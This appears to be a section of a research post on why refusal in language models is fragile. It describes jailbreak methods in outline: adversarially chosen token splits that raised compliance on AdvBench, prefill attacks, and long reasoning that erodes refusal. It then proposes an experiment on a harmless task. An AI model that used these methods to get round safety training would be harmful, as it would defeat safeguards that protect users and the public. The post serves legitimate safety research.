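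Refusal was more fragile. Geh and colleagues scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully they answered. On the AdvBench requests, unusual splits raised the average score from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo. Most requests still did not get a full answer. The wording of the requests had not changed, so neither persuasion nor role-play can explain the increase.

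Geh and colleagues suggest that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly for the normal splits, the only ones it includes. If so, the failure would come from a gap in the training data, not from a sensitive position in the response. The researchers also selected the splits used in the attack for their effect, not at random. For one request they tried random splits too, and compliance still tended to rise. That result is the closest this work comes to linking attacks with sensitivity to noise.

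### One early decision?

A defender of the explanation can reply that sampled and forced tokens act on the same early decision, even if rollouts only detect the sampled ones. Several studies have found signs of such a decision in models' internal states:

- *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the very start of a model's reasoning. It predicted quite accurately whether the final response would refuse, far better than controls that used only the text.
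- *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) found that shifts along an internal safety direction, measured at the last token of the prompt, correlated with how much safe behaviour a model lost on that prompt.
- Biroli could partly predict which random variations would succeed from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The prediction accounted for 69% of the differences between variations of the same prompt.

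Some early signals are not specific to safety. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that a refusal signal drops around the first generated token in some reasoning models, but in one of them it also drops for harmless requests.

Zur and colleagues found similar evidence for ordinary answers. They trained a probe to predict the outcome distribution at each token. Its error was 0.11 nats when it used the hidden states of the model writing the text, and 0.19 nats when it used those of a second model reading the same text. The writing model's hidden states may therefore contain information about its eventual answer that the text does not, although the second model was also smaller and may simply have understood the text less well.

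The reply makes a shared mechanism plausible, but rollouts are still an unreliable way to find weak points. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, Forking Paths Analysis will find no fork, although a prefill can still make the model comply. An early signal also doesn't always determine the outcome, as Kwon's prefill experiments showed. Some attacks use long reasoning to weaken refusal over many steps, which is hard to attribute to a single early decision.

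### A test on a harmless task

Researchers could test the prediction about positions without harmful requests. They could insert the same wrong step, such as a miscopied number, at high- and low-sensitivity positions in solutions to mathematics problems, and count how often the final answer changes. Two positions in one response are at different distances from its end, so researchers would have to pair each high-sensitivity position with a low-sensitivity one from a different response to the same problem. The inserted step should be equally long in both responses, and about the same amount of reasoning should remain after it.

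Rollouts should determine which positions are sensitive, because entropy would also select harmless wording choices like those Pang and colleagues found. A second set of rollouts should then check the selected positions, to exclude false alarms like many of the apparent cliff tokens.

Suppose the wrong step changes 65% of answers at sensitive positions and 50% at stable ones. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of trials in each arm is

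n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.65 − 0.5)² ≈ 166

or about 170 in round numbers. These trials have to be independent, and several continuations of the same text are not. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) shows how to handle this. It inserted statements of confidence at the points where models had made errors, and sampled 6,400 continuations from just 80 partial solutions for each of three models. Its standard errors treat continuations of the same problem as related. In the proposed experiment, if eight continuations of each text had a correlation of 0.5, each arm would need about 765 continuations from 96 problems to match 170 independent trials. Taking one continuation from each of 170 problems would be simpler.

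Answers also change without any wrong step. If 65% of answers change after a wrong step at sensitive positions and 50% at stable ones, but 40% and 10% would have changed anyway, then the wrong step added 25 points at the sensitive positions and 40 at the stable ones. Comparing the raw figures would wrongly suggest that the step had more effect at sensitive positions. Choosing pairs of positions with the same success probability would remove most of this problem. Otherwise the experiment needs control arms in which the inserted step is correct, and detecting a 15-point difference between the two increases would take about 280 independent trials in each of the four arms.

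The experiment should also include wrong steps the model generated itself at each position, not just the identical forced ones. If the model's own errors do more damage at sensitive positions but forced errors do equal damage everywhere, rollouts would help predict the effects of ordinary mistakes but would be a poor guide to attacks. If both kinds of error do more damage at sensitive positions, the test would be worth repeating on refusals, using a model trained to decline a harmless topic such as gardening.
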